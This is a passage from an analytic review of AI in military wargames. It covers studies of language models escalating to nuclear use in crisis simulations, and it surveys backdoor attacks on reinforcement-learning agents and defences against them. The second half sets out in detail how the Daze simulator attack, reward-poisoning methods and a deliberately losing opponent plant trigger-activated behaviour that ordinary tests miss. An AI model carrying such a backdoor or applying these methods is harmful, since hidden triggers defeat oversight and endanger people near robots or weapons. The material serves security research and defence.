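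*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human experts in a wargame. Working in 48 teams, 214 national security experts advised a US president in a fictional crisis in the Taiwan Strait. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately, with one model writing the discussion of a whole team of six. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions. It needed no referee because, whatever the players did in the first move, the second began with the same accident, in which an AI-enabled weapon misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese maritime militia.

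GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 of the 21 actions, choosing each about as often as they did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. A match means only that a statistical test found no significant difference, and a few of the mismatches matter more than the total. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels when its briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalating the crisis. The first priority was to protect American service members, which may have led the model to fire more often.

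Lamparth and colleagues described every member of some teams as a strict pacifist and every member of others as an aggressive sociopath, but the models' choices did not differ significantly. The simulated advisers also rarely disagreed, even when instructed to argue. These models are old, and newer ones may play a role better. But a planner who asks a model to imitate a particular enemy general should first check that changing the general's description changes the model's choices.

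### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) built a much longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action. The signal did not have to match the action, and both sides moved at the same time.

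The models chose from 30 actions. Eight were concessions, one returned all forces to their starting positions, eleven applied diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure, and ten involved nuclear weapons. A program then shifted territory towards the side that had chosen the more escalatory action, roughly in proportion to the gap between the two choices. A side won outright when the territorial balance reached five points in its favour.

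The tournament Payne published in February had 21 games and 329 turns in total. At least one side reached tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack, meaning attack on the enemy's cities, in 76%. Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because a rule that simulates accidents raised the action it had chosen to the top of the escalation scale.

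| Model | Games at tactical use or above | Games at strategic threat or above | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The 95% is a share of games, and an average game contained about 31 choices, two per turn. If each choice had the same independent chance $p$ of reaching tactical use, the share of games in which this happened at least once would be

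$$1-(1-p)^{31}$$

This equals 95% when $p$ is about 9%. A player that picked actions at random would choose at least one nuclear action in 99.9% of games of that length, because six of the 30 actions count as nuclear. A high rate per game can therefore come from a fairly modest rate per decision, though 9% is not an estimate of how often the models chose nuclear actions, because real choices in a crisis depend on one another.

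The count also includes threats. Payne gave every action a hidden number and counted everything from 450 upwards as tactical nuclear use, but the actions at 850 and 950 only threaten a strategic strike. Claude described one of them as "staying below actual nuclear use". Payne reports three cases in which a side made such a threat when the nuclear threshold had not been crossed. If these came in three separate games where nobody later fired a nuclear weapon, the rate of actual use would drop to 17 of 21 games, or 81%. That would still be far above the rate in real crises, none of which has led to nuclear use since 1945.

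The absence of concessions is harder to attribute to chance. The models made about 650 choices and never picked any of the eight concessions, even when losing. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may let models learn to escalate but not to capitulate. A simpler explanation is the scoring rule, under which a side that conceded lost territory unless its opponent backed down at least as far. Under another rule, threats against cities had much less effect on territory until one side had crossed the nuclear threshold. The models never saw the numbers used in these rules, but they could see the results after each turn.

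Some scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, both leaders were told that failure to strike first meant "certain destruction". Another warned that the regime would fall and that all options had to be considered. Both scenarios had deadlines, and GPT-5.2 was the model whose behavior changed most under a deadline. It reached tactical use in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the tournament can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the briefing. Even so, testing GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have led to a serious underestimate of how readily it escalates.

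### Objectives, menus and training text

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) expected similar escalation but didn't see it at first. The two analysts, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, gave their AI players a border dispute between nuclear-armed Red and Blue and let them set their own aims and write their own moves. The countries carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. In the third set-up, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

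They suggest that escalation comes from the game's objectives and not from the model's disposition. They acknowledge that they can prove little, since each set-up had only a few runs. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways, since it had no specified goals at first and no menu of moves, and they don't know which difference mattered. As they describe it, though, the third set-up changed only the objective, so nuclear use evidently doesn't require a menu.

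Earlier in the year, Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggested that training text may explain why models fail to de-escalate. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats, resolve and commitment, and far fewer authors explain how to end a nuclear war or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, while officials express their doubts in private. A model therefore learns mostly from the threats. Panda and Reddie call this explanation plausible but don't test it. An enemy could also poison the training data by adding misleading text.

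If training text alone were enough to make a model use nuclear weapons, League and Dawson's first two set-ups would probably have ended worse. Still, the training text and the instruction to win can both matter. A model may use nuclear weapons because the strategists it learned from discuss them so much, but do so only when told to win.

Payne's results suggest that the game alone doesn't explain why models escalate. In a scenario about the loyalty of allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns, with the same rules and menu of actions, and never went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. There was only one game per pairing, so luck may explain part of the difference. Differences in training are the more likely reason. The strategy books in the training data wouldn't explain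 the difference, since all three models presumably learned from much the same classics.

The wording of the question can also determine whether a model answers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game over a fictional resource called oranium, in which a model chooses a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 is a nuclear launch. The researchers scripted the first nine rounds and left only the tenth to the model, so that only the language of the prompt varied. They chose this format partly because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch. A model that refuses the direct question can therefore still answer when given a scale of options, and a safety test that asks only the direct question would miss this. The game also removes the main reason not to launch, since the other side has no nuclear weapons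 and cannot retaliate.

League and Dawson propose an experiment that would settle much of the argument. One fixed version of one model would play one scenario in four forms, with or without a menu and with or without a set goal. They estimate that a few hundred runs would be enough. Running each form 100 times would give about an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference in nuclear use between any two forms. That should be ample if the goal affects nuclear use as much as their third set-up suggests.

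### Emery's hypothesis about moral costs

The suspicion that computers make wargames more violent is older than language models. In a 2021 history of wargaming at RAND in the 1950s, J. R. Emery argued that abstract, computer-assisted games are more likely to end in escalation, including nuclear use, because they hide the moral consequences of war. A policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, cites a 2021 finding that heavily automated wargames have more often led to nuclear use.

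The hypothesis combines two explanations for escalation that call for different remedies. If players escalate because they see a score instead of deaths, describing the consequences more fully should restrain them, but this may have no effect if they escalate because a computer has no empathy. The historical pattern is consistent with both explanations, and the automated games may also have differed from the others in their scenarios and rules.

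Drinkall (2025) took Emery's point into account in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* by designing a game with realistic and morally significant targets. Six nations, all run by the same model, fought an air conflict over 14 turns. Each nation took three actions per turn from a list of 30, including strikes on five kinds of civilian target, such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran the game 30 times each with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. At least one civilian strike occurred in about 17% of the runs with Gemini, 33% with GPT-4o and 67% with LLaMA.

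As in Payne's tournament, each run contains many choices, up to 252 here. Making all 252 at random would produce an average of 42 civilian strikes. LLaMA averaged 3.47 and Gemini 0.90, so both avoided civilian targets most of the time. But even one deliberate attack on a purely civilian hospital is illegal, so a low average would not reassure a commander whose planning software recommended one. Drinkall warns that the menu may have encouraged aggression, because half of its actions were strikes. The benchmark also has no human baseline.

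The models' choices became more harmful as the game went on. Drinkall used a few historical cases to assign an expected number of civilian deaths to each kind of civilian target and each kind of dual-use target, such as a railway station, that serves both civilians and armed forces. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 expected deaths in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test that stopped after one turn would have missed this increase. The numbers are useful only for comparison.

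On Emery's hypothesis, the benchmark shows that identifying a target as a hospital doesn't reliably protect it. Drinkall didn't run a version with anonymous targets, so it's unclear whether the label helped. League and Dawson's Red and Blue were also abstractions, yet they stayed out of war until Red received its objective, so abstraction alone doesn't seem to be enough to start a war. A direct test would have people and models play the same game twice, once with only a score for territory and once with estimates of the dead after every move. None of these experiments did that, so the hypothesis remains plausible but largely untested.

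### An AI Russia that was too reasonable

Models don't always play too aggressively. In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran a crisis game in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior officers from NATO countries. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a scenario in which Russia anchors a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard under naval escort. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, ChatGPT blocked the approach with coast guard ships, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, complained to the United Nations and staged media footage that made the boarding look like aggression.

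The attachés recognised this mixture of pressure and deniability, and it divided them over how to respond. But the AI never made a nuclear threat or did anything that looked disproportionate or emotional. Experts on Russia who reviewed the game found the AI too logical and measured, without the paranoia, fear of humiliation and brinkmanship they associate with the Kremlin. Its orders also went through without the corruption, shortages and communication breakdowns that affect real Russian operations.

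Wolfe traces much of this to the prompt, which penalised escalation and assigned weights to Russian institutions but didn't describe Vladimir Putin's personality or attitude to risk. In Payne's game, by contrast, the scoring rewarded escalation and the models escalated. The two games used different models and scenarios, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it fits League and Dawson's suspicion that the set-up accounts for much of the models' behaviour. Because the prompt penalised escalation, the model's restraint in the Arctic game is no evidence that either ChatGPT or Russia would be restrained.

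A person checked the AI's moves for obvious errors, but some still got through. The AI offered Poland better terms on Russian liquefied natural gas, which Russia doesn't export to Poland. It also based a "Scientific Safety Zone" on a maritime safety convention that, as the Latvian attaché pointed out, doesn't provide for such zones. The second mistake is a problem in a wargame because the real Russia might well invent a legal claim. A player can't tell a deliberate bluff from a factual error, and may learn to expect the wrong kind of deception.

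### The Air Force's plan for AI players

The US Air Force wants AI players on a much larger scale. In November 2025 it asked companies for systems in which AI agents represent "every entity" in a game and respond in real time. The agents would play against each other, against people or alongside them. The Pentagon's push to improve wargaming goes back to 2015, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work wrote that the military's ability to run wargames had "atrophied", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants to Transform Its Wargames with AI*.

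The Air Force is also developing WarMatrix, a cloud-based system that brings AI into its wargames (Heckmann, *Air Force Leveraging AI for Advanced Wargaming*, 2026). It showed the system at a two-week wargame that ended on 27 March 2026 and had more than 150 participants (U.S. Air Force, *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability*, 2026).

Giving every entity its own agent could show some details that a merged unit hides, such as two columns arriving at different times. But it also creates more chances for error. If a game has 1,000 agents and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving an absurd order on any turn, at least one will do so on about 63% of turns. A human referee might catch a strange order from a single agent playing Russia, but would struggle to follow 1,000 agents in real time.

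Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force department's studies and analysis, said on 30 November 2026 that the fog of war, even on the American side, "is not something we really know how to incorporate" (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). He suggested that AI might help if developers could build personas of commanders and operators. The Air Force plans to use the same tools for the enemy side, though Niewood acknowledged that adversaries may think differently.

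Personas are worth trying, since the Arctic game suffered without one for Putin. But models told to play pacifists and sociopaths made the same choices, so writing a persona into a prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will act on it. The Air Force could check this cheaply by running the same battle many times with a cautious and a reckless commander persona and comparing their orders.

Even a convincing persona would reproduce only part of the uncertainty of war. A commander acts on reports that arrive late, contradict each other or are false, and the simulator has to control which reports reach whom. Payne's game included a little of this uncertainty, because only the side that had an accident was told that its escalation was unintended. Designers of an Air Force wargame would have to build in similar gaps and errors for every sensor, radio and headquarters, with little data on how often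 each one misleads people in a real war.

### What the games can establish

A single run in which a model recommends a nuclear strike can disprove the claim that it never would, but no number of runs without such a recommendation can prove that claim, especially if they all use the same kind of prompt. Repeated runs can show what changes a model's behaviour if researchers vary one thing at a time and keep the model version fixed.

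But repetition doesn't remove a model's bias, any more than it removes an error in a simulator. The usual remedy is to compare the results with real events, but no two states have fought a nuclear war. Older wars offer some data, though models may repeat the history in their training data. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier in the game.

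A wargame's design affects whether it ends in victory or stalemate. All of Payne's games produced a winner, most by knockout. The rules used territory to decide the winner if time ran out, so a stalemate was hardly possible. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes other model runs in which decisive victories were rare and most crises ended in stalemate, a pause or hard bargaining. A planner asking whether limited nuclear use leads to victory could get either answer by choosing the game.

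Panda and Reddie conclude that games played only by models provide data about models, not about how people would fight. That seems right for now, and it rules out using a 95% rate in a tournament to estimate the risk of nuclear war. League and Dawson agree but expect people and AI to make future decisions together, in which case models' tendencies would affect how wars start. To study that, researchers would have to give human players an AI adviser and record how often they follow its advice, including advice the researchers know is bad. The experts in the Taiwan Strait game had no AI adviser, and the attachés in the Arctic game faced the AI only as an opponent.

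## Experiments in planting hidden behaviour through a simulator

The simulators and scenarios used with the agents and language models described so far had faults, but nobody put them there deliberately. Computer scientists have also altered training on purpose, to find out whether an attacker could plant behaviour that ordinary tests would miss. They work with video games and small robots, and one team has shown that an attacker can do this by controlling only the simulator.

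Poisoning means altering what an AI learns from so that it learns something the attacker wants. Poisoning that only makes an agent worse is easy to notice, and the developer would probably start again. A backdoor is harder to find because the hidden behaviour appears only when a particular signal, called the trigger, is present. A delivery robot with a backdoor might steer around people for months, then drive straight ahead whenever a certain object comes into view.

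The attack success rate is how often the agent takes the attacker's chosen action when the trigger is present:

$$\text{ASR}=\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\Pr\left(\pi^{+}(\delta(s))=a^{+}\right)\right]$$

Here $s$ is a situation, $\delta(s)$ is the same situation with the trigger added, $\pi^{+}$ is the poisoned policy and $a^{+}$ is the attacker's chosen action. To avoid suspicion, the attacker also wants the agent to do its normal job well. If $V_{\pi}(s)$ is the expected score from $s$ onwards under an honestly trained policy $\pi$, the attacker wants $V_{\pi^{+}}(s)$ to be about the same.

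A test without the trigger measures only that normal score. A developer could run 72,000 simulated tests, as Niu and colleagues did for missile evasion, and learn nothing about a backdoor whose trigger never appeared in them.

### Where an attacker can interfere

| What the attacker alters | Access needed | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | The simulator, or its connection to the agent | Showing the agent a trigger |
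| Transition rule | The simulator's code | Making chosen actions turn out well or badly |
| Reward | The program that scores each step | Paying the agent for the attacker's action |
| Stored data | The training computer's memory or files | Rewriting finished runs before the agent learns from them |
| Opponents | Supply or control of another player | Using an opponent's moves as the trigger |
| Scoring of tests | The program that grades the finished agent | Hiding a bad result, but not planting one |

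Access also determines how much the attacker knows. An attacker who interferes while the simulation runs has to decide at every step without knowing how the run will end, while one who can alter stored data can wait until the run is over and then choose what to change. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea call these inner-loop and outer-loop attacks in *SleeperNets*. Their own outer-loop attack needs control of the victim's training process, an assumption they defend as realistic because server break-ins are common. But an attacker with that much access could often do something simpler, such as replacing the finished agent.

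### Attacks that needed the reward

Early backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning manipulated the agent's rewards. TrojDRL, from 2019, showed an agent the trigger, then gave it a fixed reward for taking the action the attacker wanted and a fixed penalty for taking any other.

Fixed bonuses and penalties fail when the attacker's chosen action gives up too much reward. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) gives an example in which the normal action earns one point on every later step and the attacker's action ends the run with nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, the normal action is worth 99 points. The attacker would need a bonus for the chosen action and a penalty for the normal one of about 50 points each, in a task where no unaltered reward is above 1.

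SleeperNets calculates how much it must alter the reward in each situation, so it can succeed where TrojDRL fails, but the altered rewards can still be detected. In the video game Q\*bert, where unaltered rewards lie between 0 and 1, the two attacks produced rewards from −5 to +6, so a simple check for impossible rewards catches both. Adversarial inception avoids this check by keeping rewards within the normal range and rewriting the record of finished runs so that the attacker's chosen action seems to have led to good results.

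A person who only writes the simulator can't do any of this, because common robot simulators such as MuJoCo and PyBullet take an action and return the next state, and the developer's own program calculates the reward.

### How Daze works

In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe an attack called Daze that works without changing or observing the reward. DARPA funded the work, which they presented at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference.

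The attacker builds an accurate simulator, adds the attack to it and releases the simulator for others to use. On a small share of steps, the simulator adds a trigger to what the agent observes. If the agent responds with the attacker's chosen action, the simulator doesn't carry out that action, and the run continues as though the trigger hadn't appeared. If the agent does anything else, the simulator replaces its choices with random actions for a few steps.

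When the trigger appears, the simulator moves the agent's controls at random unless the agent takes the action the attacker wants. Random control lowers the reward in almost any task, so the learning algorithm moves the policy away from the other actions, and the attacker doesn't need to know what the task is. Suppose a simulated jet would survive 80% of the time from its present position, but only 60% of the time if its controls moved at random for the next second. When the trigger appears, the attacker's chosen action keeps the chance of survival at 80%, and every other action cuts it to 60%.

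The chosen action, such as diving at the ground, may be disastrous in the real world. The agent can't learn this from the altered simulator, because it never experiences the result of that action while the trigger is present. Daze therefore deliberately creates a sim-to-real gap and confines it to situations the attacker can bring about later.

### Why the two theorems hold

Rathbun and colleagues prove that any policy that earns the highest possible score in the altered simulator always takes the attacker's action when the trigger is present. They also prove that such a policy is optimal for the original task whenever the trigger is absent. Both proofs assume that acting at random is never part of an optimal policy.

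The attacker's action carries no penalty, while any other action in its place triggers a period of random control, which is strictly worse by assumption. A policy that sometimes takes another action could therefore always improve by switching to the attacker's. A policy that always takes the attacker's action where the attacker wants it never triggers random control, so the altered simulator responds to it just as the unaltered one would. The best such policy's other actions must therefore also be optimal in the unaltered simulator.

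The assumption that random control hurts the agent is mild but can fail in some situations. For example, a second of random control might not harm a jet cruising alone at high altitude. Rathbun and colleagues argue that the results probably still hold in such cases, as long as the agent may later reach a situation where random control does hurt it.

A more serious limit is that the theorems describe perfect policies, which real training only approaches. When random control barely hurts the agent's performance, the agent has little to learn from. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the attack succeeded only 25% to 40% of the time with the shortest random spells the researchers tried, and much more often with longer ones. This supports their explanation that the random spells make the attack succeed, and it suggests that Daze might work poorly in a campaign model where a few random orders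 hardly affect the result.

### Results in simulation

The main experiments used PPO, the learning algorithm that several military teams also chose. Each figure below is an average over five training runs.

| Task | Steps with trigger | Attack success | Normal score, poisoned | Normal score, unpoisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah (running) | 1% | 92.4% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
| Hopper (hopping) | 1% | 94.1% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
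| Reacher (robot arm) | 1% | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Q\*bert | 0.3% | 99.3% | 18,052 | 17,322 |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 99.9% | 480 | 380 |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 99.4% | 592 | 629 |
| Breakout | 0.3% | 97.6% | 466 | 477 |

In the three control tasks, an attack counted as successful if every control was within 0.2 of the attacker's target, on a scale from −1 to 1. The percentages in the second column exclude steps under random control, which made up at most 0.23% of all training steps in the four games but 2% in Half Cheetah. Half Cheetah training lasted two million steps, so the trigger appeared about 20,000 times and the simulator overrode the agent on about 40,000 steps.

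The poisoned agents mostly did their normal tasks about as well as the unpoisoned ones. Rathbun and colleagues report no drop in the control tasks, although the Half Cheetah score fell by 6%. Scores on that task vary by about that much from one training run to the next. To detect the difference reliably, a developer would need an untampered simulator for comparison and roughly 13 runs in each simulator.

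Older attacks with full control of the reward succeeded between 0% and 66% of the time in the control tasks. This comparison may make Daze look better than it is, because the researchers had to adapt those attacks from games with a fixed set of actions. SleeperNets succeeded every time in the four games.

Daze also worked against other learning algorithms, though less consistently. It succeeded at least 99.5% of the time against TD3 in the control tasks. Against DQN, it succeeded 96.5% of the time in Q\*bert but only 74.1% in Breakout, with large differences between runs, until the researchers raised the share of steps with the trigger to 1%.

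Rathbun and colleagues don't report how often an unpoisoned agent would take the attacker's action anyway. The omission hardly matters when the action makes a robot fall over, but it matters when the agent often takes the action for good reasons.

### Two physical robots

The team then moved poisoned policies from simulation to real robots with depth cameras, using a physical object as the trigger. Rathbun and colleagues say this was the first time a backdoor in a reinforcement-learning agent had caused harmful behaviour in a physical robot.

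A small wheeled robot had to wait at a crossing until another robot had cleared it. Without the trigger, it waited and then drove across. In one run with the trigger, it began to stop, then accelerated into the other robot once the trigger object came into view. A larger robot had to carry a ball on a plate to a table three metres away. It did this carefully without the trigger, but turned sharply left, crashed and dropped the ball when the trigger was present.

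In simulation, the attack succeeded 92.3% of the time at the crossing and 93.2% of the time in the delivery task. The crossing figure probably counts some ordinary driving as success, since the attacker's chosen action was to accelerate, and an agent that had not been attacked would also have to accelerate to get across. The evidence from the real robots consists of videos and speed recordings from a few runs, with no success rate. Two successes in two attempts, for example, would be consistent with a true rate as low as 22%.

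The robot experiments therefore show that a backdoor can survive the move from simulation to hardware, but not that it usually does. The conditions also favoured transfer, because the researchers made the simulated rooms nearly identical to the real ones, with the same size and plain walls. A backdoor has to cross the same sim-to-real gap as the rest of the policy, and both might work less well outdoors.

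Rathbun and colleagues didn't test a military simulator or describe any case in which someone released a malicious one. In the three control tasks, the trigger was an artificial signal added to the agent's input, which no real sensor would produce. To attack a fighter or drone this way, an enemy would have to make the trigger appear on its real sensors at the right moment. The enemy would also need access to the simulator, which is probably harder to get with AFSIM than with free robot software, though a plug-in might provide it.

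### Why clean data is hard to find

Most defences against backdoors learn what normal behaviour looks like and then search for departures from it. They need clean data that the attacker hasn't touched, and a developer who has only the attacker's simulator has none. In that simulator's runs, about one step in 100 may contain the trigger, followed by the attacker's action. A detector trained on those runs would learn to treat that response to the trigger as normal.

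Most defences published since the Daze paper keep this requirement. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) describes a detector that examines each step as it happens and flags unfamiliar combinations of situation and action. Given a random triggered step and a random normal one, it rates the triggered step as more suspicious about 86% of the time. But it first needs 20,000 runs from a clean environment.

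Guo and Huang tested the detector on several older attacks, including adversarial inception, but not on Daze. Against adversarial inception in the game Pong, it caught 75% of triggered steps and wrongly flagged 10% of normal ones. At that rate, an agent that acts 50 times a second, as in the AlphaDogfight contest, would set off about five false alarms a second. If one step in 1,000 were triggered, fewer than 1% of alarms would be real.

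Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *BehaviorGuard* that backdoors change how an agent spreads its probabilities across actions, even in ordinary situations where the trigger is absent. Detecting this change could let a tester find a backdoor without guessing the trigger. But their method also measures the change against clean runs. The second Daze theorem raises further doubt, because it shows that a poisoned policy can be optimal in ordinary situations. Imperfect training may still leave traces of the backdoor, but it is not guaranteed to.

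### Searching for the trigger

*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) searches for the trigger directly, so it needs no clean data. The program tries sequences of inputs, keeps those that lower the agent's reward, and explores similar ones. It needs no access to the agent's internals. In a simulated race between two humanoid robots, where an opponent's movements were the trigger, it found a working trigger from 99.7% of random starting points, compared with 60.9% for an earlier method. It found none in agents without a backdoor. In a simulated phone network, the rate fell to 73.5% against backdoors that rarely respond to their trigger. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the search can miss rare triggers.

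The search needs a simulator, and with Daze the choice matters. If the hostile simulator itself displays the trigger, it also cancels the attacker's action, so the reward doesn't fall and the search finds nothing. If the testers instead insert candidate signals between the simulator and the agent, the simulator shouldn't cancel the action, and the harm should show up. An independently built simulator would be safer still. These are predictions, because Chen and colleagues didn't test their method on Daze.

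Another approach reconstructs the trigger from the trained model. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes several such methods and considers them applicable to reinforcement learning. These methods examine the agent instead of the simulator, which is an advantage here. But Neural Cleanse, a well-known method of this kind, requires clean data, according to Chen and colleagues, and it performed worse than PolicyGuard in Guo and Huang's tests.

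Once testers have found a trigger, they may be able to remove the backdoor without retraining the policy from scratch. For robots that follow written instructions, *TMT* (2026) trains a copy of the poisoned policy to act when the trigger is present as the original does when it is absent. The method runs the same actions side by side in a benign and a malicious environment, so the defender must already be able to produce both.

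### Attacks that look like good practice

Domain randomisation can include noisy images, faulty sensors and disturbed actions. Daze does similar things for a different purpose, so a person reading training records could easily mistake one for the other. Daze may also have some of the same benefits. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that its random actions may explain why poisoned agents sometimes beat other agents at the normal task.

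Legitimate disturbances shouldn't depend on whether the agent obeyed a particular signal, but Daze replaces the agent's actions with random ones after every response to the trigger except one. A developer could search for this pattern by logging each observation, the action the agent chose and the action the simulator carried out. The pattern would be easiest to find early in training, because the random spells become rarer as the agent learns to obey.

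The search would still be difficult. The developer doesn't know which feature of an observation is the trigger, and testing millions of features would turn up many coincidental matches. The simulator may also not reveal which action it carried out. Large projects run hundreds or thousands of simulations at once, too many for anyone to watch.

### Inspecting the code and building a second simulator

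Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators whose code the user can read, though they call code analysis "not infallible". A reviewer has a fair chance of noticing a rule that replaces the agent's actions after one particular response, but a lower chance if the rule sits among hundreds of legitimate randomisation settings. A review also does not cover a plug-in added later, or a program built from code other than the code reviewed.

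Code inspection is of little use when the simulator is a neural network. Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026) attacked such simulators, known as world models, in *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*. They left the network unchanged but altered its input images in ways meant to be invisible to people. This made the network's predictions collapse unless the agent took the action the attacker wanted. When 5% of starting situations were altered, agents in a simple navigation task learned a backdoor and still did the normal task as well as unpoisoned agents.

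That attack requires knowledge of the network's internal workings, which is realistic for a public model but less so for a secret military one. The team also tried to make a larger video-generating model produce dangerous demonstrations from harmless instructions. The success rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the object, the wording and the camera angle. The videos were too poor to train a robot, and some objects appeared from nowhere. The safety filters the team tried were unreliable or useless against the attack.

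A second simulator from an independent team would help more, but only if developers use it correctly. *PolySim* (2025) describes training humanoid robots in several simulators at once, for much the same reason as the designers of Norway's LEAD. Training this way can reduce unintentional errors, but it is a weaker remedy for a backdoor. The trigger never appears in the simulators without the backdoor, so the agent doesn't learn from them that obeying it is harmful.

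Mixing simulators dilutes the poisoning. If one simulator in four were hostile and showed the trigger on 1% of its steps, the agent would encounter it on 0.25% of all steps. But in Hopper, Daze still succeeded 87% of the time when the trigger appeared on 0.25% of steps. That experiment used a single simulator, so it gives only a rough idea of what mixing would achieve.

Testing the finished agent in an independent simulator has the same weakness, because the hidden behaviour won't show if its trigger never appears. The second simulator is more useful as a source of clean runs for detectors like PolicyGuard, or as a place to search for triggers. Developers could also give both simulators the same situations and actions and compare the results. Two untampered simulators will give slightly different results almost everywhere, whereas a manipulated one should occasionally produce a result that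 the chosen action can't explain. The comparison would miss an attack that stayed inactive during the check.

Hand-written safety rules, like the Brazilian air-combat team's collision avoidance, could stop a poisoned agent from flying into the ground or another aircraft even if nobody has found the backdoor. They wouldn't stop an action that is normally safe, such as turning away from a target or holding fire.

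## Experiments in poisoning training data, opponents and intelligence inputs

Daze requires a malicious simulator, a risk that a careful developer can avoid by writing the simulator in-house. But even an in-house simulator relies on outside inputs, such as opponents for the agent to practise against, recordings of experts, software libraries, pretrained models and estimates of enemy weapons. An attacker who controls one of these can interfere without changing the simulator's code.

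### A training partner that loses on purpose

Agents that learn to fight need opponents to train against, and developers often download one to save time. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) showed that a hostile opponent can plant a backdoor in an agent just by playing against it. The Australian Department of Defence partly funded the team, which came from the University of Melbourne and Australia's defence science agency and presented the work at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference.

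The hostile opponent sees only what any player would see and makes only legal moves. It contains one policy that plays to win, another that loses as fast as it can, and a detector that infers the victim's last action from changes in the game. It usually plays to win but occasionally gives the trigger by doing nothing for four steps. If the victim responds with the attacker's chosen actions, which in Pong also meant doing nothing for four steps, the opponent loses on purpose until it has given the victim a set amount of reward. Otherwise it resumes playing to win.

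Suppose the chosen actions cost the victim $c$ points, and the opponent gives away $G$ points about $k$ steps later. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the victim gains by obeying if

$$\gamma^{k}G>c$$

When $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $k$ is 10, the gift keeps about 90% of its value. The missile-evasion simulator of Niu and colleagues uses short time steps, so a gift that arrived one second later would keep only 13%. Such a simulator may therefore be harder to attack this way than a video game, though this is only a prediction from the formula.

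The main experiments used three Atari games. The table shows the results for victims trained with PPO and a 3% trigger rate, which Liu and colleagues describe as corrupting 3% of the data. The last three columns show the victim's average score when its opponent spent 0%, 10% or 30% of its steps on the trigger.

| Game | Victim's network | Trigger success | Score, 0% | Score, 10% | Score, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
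| Pong | Recent frames only | 34.4% | 15.3 | 12.5 | 9.4 |
| Pong | With memory | 48.0% | 14.1 | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| Boxing | Recent frames only | 35.0% | 87.6 | 69.4 | 57.1 |
| Boxing | With memory | 91.3% | 82.6 | 67.9 | 13.1 |
| Surround | Recent frames only | 67.3% | 8.9 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Surround | With memory | 83.2% | 9.0 | 4.5 | 0.7 |

The paper's headline figures, a success rate above 90% and an 80% fall in the victim's score, describe the attack at its best. In Boxing, the score of the victim with memory fell by 84% when the opponent stood still for 30% of its steps, but by only 18% when it stood still for 10%. The lowest success rate, 31.4%, came from Pong with a different learning algorithm. Networks with memory were more vulnerable, probably because the victim has to connect its idle steps with a later reward. An air-combat agent would need that kind of memory to remember an enemy its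 sensors have lost.

Liu and colleagues report that training under attack looked normal. But in Pong, when the victim's network had no memory, its score against an honest opponent fell from 18.9 with no attack to 15.3 at the 3% rate. A developer who had also trained an agent against a trustworthy partner might notice the drop. At the 1% rate, the score stayed at 18.8 and the trigger still worked 33% of the time.

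The team tested a common defence, training the victim further against honest opponents. In Surround, 128,000 extra steps cut the attack's success rate only from 83.2% to 69.5%. Using a varied set of opponents from the start didn't remove the backdoor either. But the hostile opponent must track how much reward it has given away and switch between policies, which an ordinary neural network can't quite do alone. A developer who accepted only the network's weights and ran them with in-house code would probably block the attack in its present form.

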